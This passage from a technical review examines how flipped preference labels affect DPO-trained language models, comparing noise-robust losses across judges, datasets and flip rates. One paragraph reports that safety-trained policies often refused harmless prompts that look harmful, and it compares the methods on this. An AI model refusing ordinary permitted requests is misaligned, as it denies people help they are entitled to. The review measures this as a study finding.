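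So RW-DPO does find some flips, but PLC-DPO gets the same win rate without doing so, at least in these runs. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from the final policies and found that a flipped pair received 0.99 to 1.02 times as much correction as a clean one. PLC-DPO may have targeted flips better earlier in training, which this calculation would not show. But Cho and colleagues' own results are mixed. In a second test, which corrupted hard pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, the chance of ranking a flipped pair above an unflipped one was 29% at a 5% flip rate, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At the two lowest rates, the method tended to rank correct labels as more suspect than wrong ones.

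Even RW-DPO finds too few flips to explain its win rate. At 30% flips, it flagged 29.6% of the flipped pairs and 12.9% of the clean ones. About 26% of the pairs left at full weight still had wrong labels. Judging from the DPO results at 20% and 30% flips, ordinary DPO would score about 38% with 26% wrong labels, while RW-DPO scored 55%. Finding flips would then account for 3 of the 21 points by which RW-DPO beat DPO. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the flagged flips are the ones the policy contradicts most, and those do more harm than average. Still, the gap between 3 and 21 points is very large.

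Both methods also beat clean-label DPO on data with no injected flips. In Cho and colleagues' ablation on such data, removing PLC-DPO's ability to reverse labels cut its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, so reversal accounted for most of its advantage.

### Other explanations

**Some of the original labels are bad.** UltraFeedback Binarized takes the highest-scored of four responses as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one, so some pairs are close calls. A method that discounts such pairs could beat DPO even when no flips are injected. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on the difficult examples in this dataset lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The label corrections in *RLTHF* also improved DPO on two other datasets.

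Bad labels already in the data could explain some of Cho and colleagues' results across datasets. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.7% on UltraFeedback but only about 50% on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which they describe as comparatively clean. But it was 74.3% on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses, where there should be fewer bad labels to fix. Existing bad labels also can't explain why the win rate stays flat as flips are added. At most, they explain the lead of 3 or 4 points at 0% added flips.

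**The DPO baseline is undertrained or poorly tuned.** On the normal scale used earlier for win rates, the second epoch improved clean-label DPO by 0.31, while the corrected methods' 54% win rate against clean-label training is a lead of only 0.10. A third epoch that helped a third as much as the second would erase that lead.

More training doesn't always help. When Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several DPO variants, the best win rate fell from 61.3% after one epoch to 59.5% after two. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, also found that DPO depends strongly on the learning rate and β, and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another. Cho and colleagues tried 24 variations of PLC-DPO's settings, all of which beat DPO, but they report no similar search for DPO. Luo and colleagues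 adopted the same learning rate and β.

**The methods amplify what the policy already prefers.** Both reduce the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with the policy's preferences, or in PLC-DPO's case get less support from the policy than usual, whether the label or the policy is wrong. With less training signal opposing its preferences, the policy moves further in the same direction. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the policy's score gaps larger, and they standardize the gaps for that reason.

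Such amplification should help against random flips, which mainly weaken preferences. In Luo and colleagues' simulations of random flips, no method improved noticeably on the direction that DPO learned. RW-DPO reduced the total error from 0.63 to 0.38 by getting the strength of the preferences right. In a language model, a larger learning rate or a longer run might have a similar effect.

Amplification would explain why the methods lead when no labels are flipped, why PLC-DPO doesn't need to target flipped pairs, and why accuracy falls, since the policy ignores correct labels that contradict it. It seems the most plausible account of the RW-DPO benchmark, but other evidence counts against it as a full explanation. In Cho and colleagues' ablation, rescaling the score gaps alone gave an average win rate of only 51.2%. On HH-RLHF, every method eventually became worse than the starting model,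 but PLC-DPO declined much later than the others. A method that only pushed the policy further should have declined sooner.

### An experiment that would separate them

The researcher knows which labels are flipped, so one experiment can control where the correction falls. At 30% flips, it would run RW-DPO in its published form and in two restricted forms. One may lower the weights of flipped pairs only, and the other may lower the weights of unflipped pairs only. Ordinary DPO would train on the same flipped labels, with its learning rate, β and training length tuned as carefully as RW-DPO's settings. The explanations predict different results:

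| Run | RW-DPO finds flips | RW-DPO amplifies preferences | RW-DPO discounts bad original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects flipped pairs only | keeps most of its gain | loses much of it | loses the lead it had without flips |
| Corrects unflipped pairs only | loses most of its gain | keeps much of it | keeps the lead it had without flips |
| Ordinary DPO, tuned | stays behind | catches up | stays behind |

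A fifth policy, DPO tuned on the clean labels, would be the comparison model. Every policy needs several checkpoints, each with its distance from the starting model recorded, because amplification predicts that DPO and RW-DPO will have similar quality at equal distance. A second judge should score the same responses, and each policy needs a human-labelled sample to measure both judges' errors.

The compute needed is modest. Luo and colleagues report that a two-epoch RW-DPO run takes 3.2 to 5.4 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so five policies with five seeds each would take roughly 80 to 135 hours, plus the tuning runs. Differences of about 4 points would be significant with five seeds, assuming the largest spread they saw between RW-DPO runs, 2.9 points. The published gap between RW-DPO and ordinary DPO at 30% flips is 21 points, so the experiment could detect even a partial loss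 of the gain.

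## Findings that hold across yardsticks

PLC-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO shrank by more than half when a second judge scored the same responses. Broader claims about label noise deserve the same test. Five of them recur in the literature:

- More flipped labels give a worse policy.
- Preference training still helps when a large share of the labels is wrong.
- The damage accelerates as the flip rate approaches 50%.
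- The kind of noise matters little.
- Training losses designed for noisy labels beat ordinary DPO, in a stable order.

Much of the support for the second, third and fourth findings comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who used one gold reward model and compared each policy with its starting model. A claim is more credible if it also holds with other judges, other comparison models and new training runs.

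### Three scores for the same policies

Kim and colleagues developed DPO-PRO, a variant of DPO for noisy preferences, and scored its UltraFeedback policies with the reward model Eurus and with GPT-4o-mini. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same policies and adds a third score, so the two papers amount to one experiment. Neither reports repeated runs or error bars.

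The method starts from a probability q that one response is better than the other. It allows the true probability to differ from q by up to √(ρ·q(1 − q)), and trains on whichever value in that range most contradicts the policy's current preference. A larger ρ makes the policy more cautious. If the range includes one half, the loss is lowest when the policy has no preference between the two responses.

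The noise changes these probabilities. A preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66 at a 30% flip rate. At 60% it becomes 0.42, so the labels favour the worse response. The two win rates below compare the policy's response with the dataset's preferred one. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that trains against a worst-case version of the whole dataset.

| Score | Flip rate | DPO | Dr.DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
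|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus win rate | 0% | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| | 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| | 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Eurus average score | 0% | 877 | 898 | 924 | 913 | 781 |
| | 30% | 729 | 754 | 713 | 695 | 656 |
| | 60% | 400 | 419 | 447 | 500 | 499 |
| GPT-4o-mini win rate | 0% | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 40.3 |
| | 30% | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
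| | 60% | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.0 |

With clean labels, the best method depends on the yardstick. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.008 ranks first on both Eurus scores, while Dr.DPO ranks first on the GPT-4o-mini score. At 30% flips, Dr.DPO ranks first on all three scores, followed by ordinary DPO and then every version of DPO-PRO. At 60%, every version of DPO-PRO ranks ahead of Dr.DPO and ordinary DPO on all three. *Lightweight Robust* says that DPO-PRO leads on the Eurus scores at all noise levels, but its own results at 30% show Dr.DPO and ordinary DPO ahead. The public-health paper describes the 30% result correctly.

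DPO-PRO wins at the 60% flip rate, reversing the earlier pattern, because it learns less from the labels, which is an advantage only when they are misleading. At that flip rate, every pair's probability is within 0.1 of one half, while the allowed range at ρ = 0.1 extends about 0.15 on either side. The loss therefore doesn't favor either response on any pair, so the policy should stay close to its starting model.

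### More flipped labels, worse policy

In the table above, every method gets worse at each step on all three scores. Safety data give the same overall result, with more exceptions. *CompassDPO* trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each policy's response was safer than the dataset's preferred one on about 3,000 test pairs. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, labelled responses to 798 prompts as safe or unsafe.

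| Policy | Win rate | Unsafe, MD-Judge | Unsafe, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 41.1 | 71.3 | 26.3 |
| DPO, 0% flips | 44.2 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| DPO, 10% | 45.1 | 60.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO, 20% | 43.2 | 66.3 | 23.9 |
| DPO, 30% | 41.8 | 69.1 | 25.2 |

As label flips increase from 0 to 30%, the win rate falls by only 2.4 points, while the share of responses that MD-Judge classifies as unsafe rises by 11.9 points. At 10% flips, two of the three scores improve slightly, but within the margin of error from the test prompts, which is roughly ±2 points for the win rate and ±3 for the unsafe shares. The table has no error bars for training variation. GPT-4.1 mini was always shown the dataset's response first, so any position bias affects every win rate.

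The maternal-health task is the clearest exception. When Kim and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, scores under the human-written formulas rose by 2 to 5.5% for DPO, Dr.DPO and all four versions of DPO-PRO. The six policies learned from the same noisy preferences, so their rises are closer to one result than to six. Win rates judged by GPT-4o-mini fell for three of the policies, rose for two and stayed the same for one.

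The *Lightweight Robust* paper used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, for the same task. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% and raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. The dataset has only 190 prompts, including those used for training. Even testing on all of them would leave a margin of error of ±7 points, and the actual test set was smaller, so these results are weak evidence on whether noise helps.

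Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to the properties of each pair instead of at random. They used a formula to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length. They tuned the formula so that the desired share of pairs had a flip probability above 0.8, then reversed those pairs and trained Pythia-1B with DPO. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts. The researchers also measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

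| Flip rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH-Golden: accuracy | HH-Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in label noise on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovers after 20% noise and ends less than 3 points below its starting value. The rise from 56.4 to 64.7 is too large to come from the choice of test prompts. It could come from variation between training runs, which Xu and colleagues didn't measure by averaging accuracy over five random test samples. The 0% row for UltraFeedback is also a poor baseline because that policy trained on all 61,100 pairs, while the others trained on the 42,400 pairs left after the researchers removed close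 calls.

Plain DPO usually performs worse as labels get worse, whichever measure researchers use. The exceptions occur at small flip rates, on small test sets, and on datasets whose original labels were already poor.

### Removing noise instead of adding it

If added noise harms a policy, removing the existing noise should improve it. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested this on four public datasets without injecting any flips. Their 13 cleaning methods use a language model, reward models, or rules of thumb about prompts and responses to find suspect pairs, then remove those pairs or reverse their labels. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and compared each resulting policy with the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a gold reward model scored them.

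| Dataset | Methods with a win-tie rate above 50% | Methods with a higher average reward than no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 11 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| All four | 45 of 52 | 22 of 52 |

Cleaning nearly always helps by the first measure, but less than half the time by the second. Much of the difference probably comes from how ties are counted. A win-tie rate counts each tie as a full win, so a policy exactly as good as its opponent scores 60% if a fifth of the comparisons are ties. The published rates are all multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests 200 test prompts and a margin of error of about ±7 points.

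In the most extreme case, Yeh and Li reversed every PKU-SafeRLHF label that a majority of six public reward models disagreed with. The resulting policy had a win-tie rate of 55.0% and about half the average reward of the policy trained on uncleaned data (3.2 against 6.3). Removing those pairs instead gave the best average reward of any method, 8.5. Yeh and Li tested both removal and reversal with five ways of finding suspect pairs, and removal gave a higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons.

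Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Its win-tie rates were also high, from 65 to 77%. The gold reward model may share some preferences with the six models that voted, but GPT-4o, a separate check, also favoured the result.

However, cleaning doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Two of the methods don't use the labels at all. They keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety of topics, and both raised the average reward on three of the four datasets. Cleaning also changed the starting model, because Yeh and Li fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in the cleaned data. For the methods that remove or reverse a fixed share of the pairs, they reported the best result from four shares, so chance alone would favour those methods.

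### Whether training still helps at high flip rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that policies trained on 45% noise still beat the starting model on most prompts. Results with other datasets and judges are much less consistent.

On UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues' DPO policy also stayed ahead of its starting model with 40% of labels flipped, winning 64.4% of comparisons. But on HH-Golden, flipping 10% of labels lowered the win rate to 34.1%. Results also varied by model. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B won 56.1% of comparisons with its starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. Mistral 7B won 45.8% with 20% flipped and 35.4% with 40% flipped.

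Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH-Golden to the large difference between its preferred and rejected responses, which makes overfitting easy. Heavier optimisation may also have contributed, since they trained Pythia-1B with a learning rate five times higher on HH-Golden than on UltraFeedback.

On the safety data, compared with the fine-tuned model, a natural reference point, DPO with clean labels raised the win rate by 3.2 points and lowered MD-Judge's unsafe share by 14.2 points. With 30% of labels flipped, the gains were 0.8 and 2.3 points, both within the margin of error. Random flips therefore removed about 75 to 85% of the benefit, more than the 60% that attenuation alone would predict. *CompassDPO* does not make clear whether DPO started from the fine-tuned model or the pretrained one. If it started from the pretrained model, the loss would be about 60 to 75%.

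The small drop in win rate hid most of this loss because DPO had gained so little. On a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, clean-label DPO raised the win rate from 35.9% to 73.7%. Flipped labels could have lowered the win rate much more on that model, but the researchers ran the flip experiment only on Pythia.

Kim and colleagues don't report scores for the starting model, but DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 at 60% flips should be close to it. With that policy as a stand-in, DPO at 30% flips is still better than no preference training on all three scores. The flips remove 27% of its gain in Eurus win rate, 39% in average Eurus score and 48% in GPT-4o-mini win rate. At 60% flips, DPO is worse than the stand-in on all three, as expected when most labels are wrong.

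In *AlpacaFarm*, people rated the PPO policy trained with 25% of its labels flipped no better than the starting model, though the flips may not be the only cause.

Training on noisy labels can be worthwhile when 40% of the labels are flipped or useless when 25% are. The flip rate at which it stops helping depends on the dataset, the model and how strongly the training optimizes.

### Whether damage accelerates near 50%

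The shape of the win-rate curve explains part of the steep fall that Gao, Alon and Metzler found above 40% noise, so a second yardstick is especially useful here.

Kim and colleagues' three flip rates allow a rough test. The attenuation factor is 1 with clean labels, 0.4 at 30% flips and −0.2 at 60%. It falls by 0.6 at each step, so a policy whose quality followed this factor would lose half as much quality at 30% flips as at 60%.

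| Score | Share of DPO's total loss by 30% flips | Share of Dr.DPO's total loss by 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus win rate | 20% | 3% |
| Eurus average score | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini win rate | 45% | 31% |

On the same DPO responses, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts plotted against noise give a nearly straight line, while the Eurus win rate bends sharply. The two Eurus statistics also differ. Over the first 30 points of noise, DPO's win rate barely moved, but its average score dropped by 17%, so the noise must have changed the size of many wins and losses without changing which side won. Every entry is below 50%, so the damage probably accelerates to some extent, but how much depends on the judge and the statistic.

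This experiment can't locate the bend because it has no measurements between 30 and 60% noise, and 60% is past the point where the labels carry no information. Reward-model experiments provide better evidence of a bend because their results don't depend on the shape of the win-rate curve. In the graded-label experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 12 points between no noise and the equivalent of 37.5% flips, then by another 19 points between 37.5% and 50%.

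Policy performance therefore falls steeply at the highest noise levels on two kinds of yardstick. The loss of 20 to 30 points of win rate per ten points of noise in Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments applies only to comparisons with the starting model. Most other label-flipping studies of policies stop at 30 or 40% noise, before the steep drop begins.

### Whether the kind of noise matters

Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference in harm among three kinds of noise. Xu and colleagues used a formula that produces a different kind. It treats pairs with similar features the same way, so a policy can learn the errors as a rule.

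Their accuracy figures suggest that it did. Suppose a policy learned the true preferences as well as it would from clean labels, but also learned to reverse its ranking on exactly the kinds of pairs that the formula reversed. At a flip rate ε, its accuracy on clean test pairs would be a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε, where a is the accuracy of a policy trained on clean labels.

| Flip rate | HH-Golden: predicted | HH-Golden: observed | UltraFeedback: predicted | UltraFeedback: observed |
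|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.1 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| 20% | 79.3 | 83.5 | 60.9 | 58.6 |
| 30% | 69.6 | 73.3 | 57.3 | 55.4 |
| 40% | 59.8 | 58.6 | 53.6 | 51.9 |

The prediction has no adjustable parameters and is never more than 4.4 points off. Random flips behave differently because they leave no rule to learn. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, randomly reversing 30% of UltraFeedback labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.4 points. With Xu and colleagues' formula, the loss at the same rate was 12.8 points. The two studies used different models and different subsets of the data, and the larger loss includes the effect of the change in training data, but these factors are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

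Xu and colleagues didn't run their own random flips, which would have settled the question. Their win rates also don't consistently support the accuracy result. On UltraFeedback, the formula's flips lowered DPO's win rate by less than 3 points at a 40% flip rate, possibly because flips tied to length trained the policy to write answers of a length that DeepSeek-V3 favors. The paper has no length figures to check this.

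The original finding still holds for errors on close calls, where a wrong label teaches little because the responses are similar. It shouldn't extend to errors that follow a recognisable feature, and Luo and colleagues' simulation, which tied label flips to a feature, supports this. Real annotators probably make both kinds. An annotator who always picks the longer of two long answers makes errors that follow length, while errors caused by afternoon tiredness mostly don't follow any feature.

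### Whether losses designed for noise beat DPO

New methods tend to win in the papers that introduce them. In *CompassDPO*, the new method had the highest win rate at every flip rate. It caps the highest losses in each batch and, after the first 30% of training, mixes in the reversed-label loss for a few pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe (MD-Judge), 0% | Unsafe (MD-Judge), 30% |
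|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO's win rate is 15.7 points higher than DPO's with clean labels and 13.3 points higher with 30% of labels flipped. Because the lead is largest without added noise, it is weak evidence that CompassDPO is robust to noise. Ordinary DPO lost the fewest points of win rate as the flip rate rose, because it started with the lowest win rate. In the ablation, capping the largest losses helped more than mixing in reversed labels, so most of the gain did not come from finding flipped pairs.

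The ranking also depends on what counts as a good response. A policy that refuses every request produces no unsafe answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, all the preference-trained policies often refused harmless prompts that look harmful. Dr.DPO refused more than CompassDPO, which refused more than DPO, so DPO is the best of the three on unnecessary refusals but the worst on safety.

A method that appears in several papers is a better test of whether the order is stable. cDPO, which softens the labels, appears in four:

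| Study and data | Flips | Yardstick | cDPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 30%, random | Skywork, win rate against clean-label DPO | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| Qu and colleagues, TL;DR | 20%, random | GPT-5.1, win rate against DPO on the same labels | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| *CompassDPO*, PKU-SafeRLHF | 30%, random | GPT-4.1 mini, win rate against the dataset's response | 42.7 | 41.8 |
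| Xu and colleagues, HH-Golden | 30%, by formula | DeepSeek-V3, win rate against the starting model | 37.8 | 21.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 40%, by formula | GPT-4o, win rate against the starting model | 34.6 | 35.4 |

cDPO is clearly worse than DPO in two rows, clearly better in one and about equal in the others. The pattern resembles that of DPO-PRO. Softening the labels keeps the policy closer to its starting model, which costs win rate when the labels still point the right way and helps when training on them does harm, as on HH-Golden. Whether a cautious loss beats DPO thus depends on how good the starting model is compared with what the noisy labels teach.

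Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO estimates the probability that each pair was flipped and corrects the loss accordingly. On HH-Golden at 40% flips, its accuracy was 98.8% and its win rate 78.6%, far above every other method. But it estimates flip probabilities with the same type of formula that the researchers used to create the flips, a large advantage it wouldn't have with real annotation errors. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it was level with DPO (66.9% against 67.0%).

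The claim that some corrected loss beats plain DPO is well supported, although the evidence usually comes from the developers of the loss. The corrected losses have no stable ranking.

### The findings side by side

In *AlpacaFarm*, human raters judged the effect of noisy training labels on a policy, but the label source changed along with the flips. The DPO flip studies in this section scored policies with AI judges, reward models, safety classifiers or a fixed reward function. A dash in the table means that the evidence above includes no human evaluation.

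| Finding | Supported by | Contradicted by | Rests on | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flips give a worse policy | Gold reward, AI-judge win rates, unsafe-response rates, accuracy | Human-written formulas on the maternal-health task; DeepSeek-V3 win rates on UltraFeedback above 20% | Good original labels and a wide range of flip rates | Support it (*AlpacaFarm*) |
| Training still helps at high flip rates | Gold win rate at 45% random flips; DeepSeek-V3 on UltraFeedback | DeepSeek-V3 on HH-Golden at 10%; GPT-4o on Mistral 7B at 20%; almost no gain on safety data at 30% | Starting model as the opponent, and the dataset | No benefit at 25% flips, with PPO (*AlpacaFarm*) |
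| Damage accelerates near 50% | Gold win rate; reward-model accuracy; Eurus scores | GPT-4o-mini win rate for DPO, which falls almost steadily | Win rate against the starting model for the size of the drop | – |
| The kind of noise matters little | Gold win rate for three kinds of noise | Accuracy when flips follow a formula; simulation with feature-tied flips | Errors that no recognisable feature predicts | – |
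| Losses designed for noise beat DPO | Skywork, Claude, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and MD-Judge, each for particular methods | All three scores for DPO-PRO at 30% flips; Skywork and GPT-5.1 for cDPO; unnecessary refusals for Dr.DPO and CompassDPO | The tuning of the DPO baseline and the training length | – |
| Those losses keep a stable order | Eurus and GPT-4o-mini at 30% flips | The same scores at 0 and 60% flips; cDPO across four studies | The flip rate and the starting model | – |
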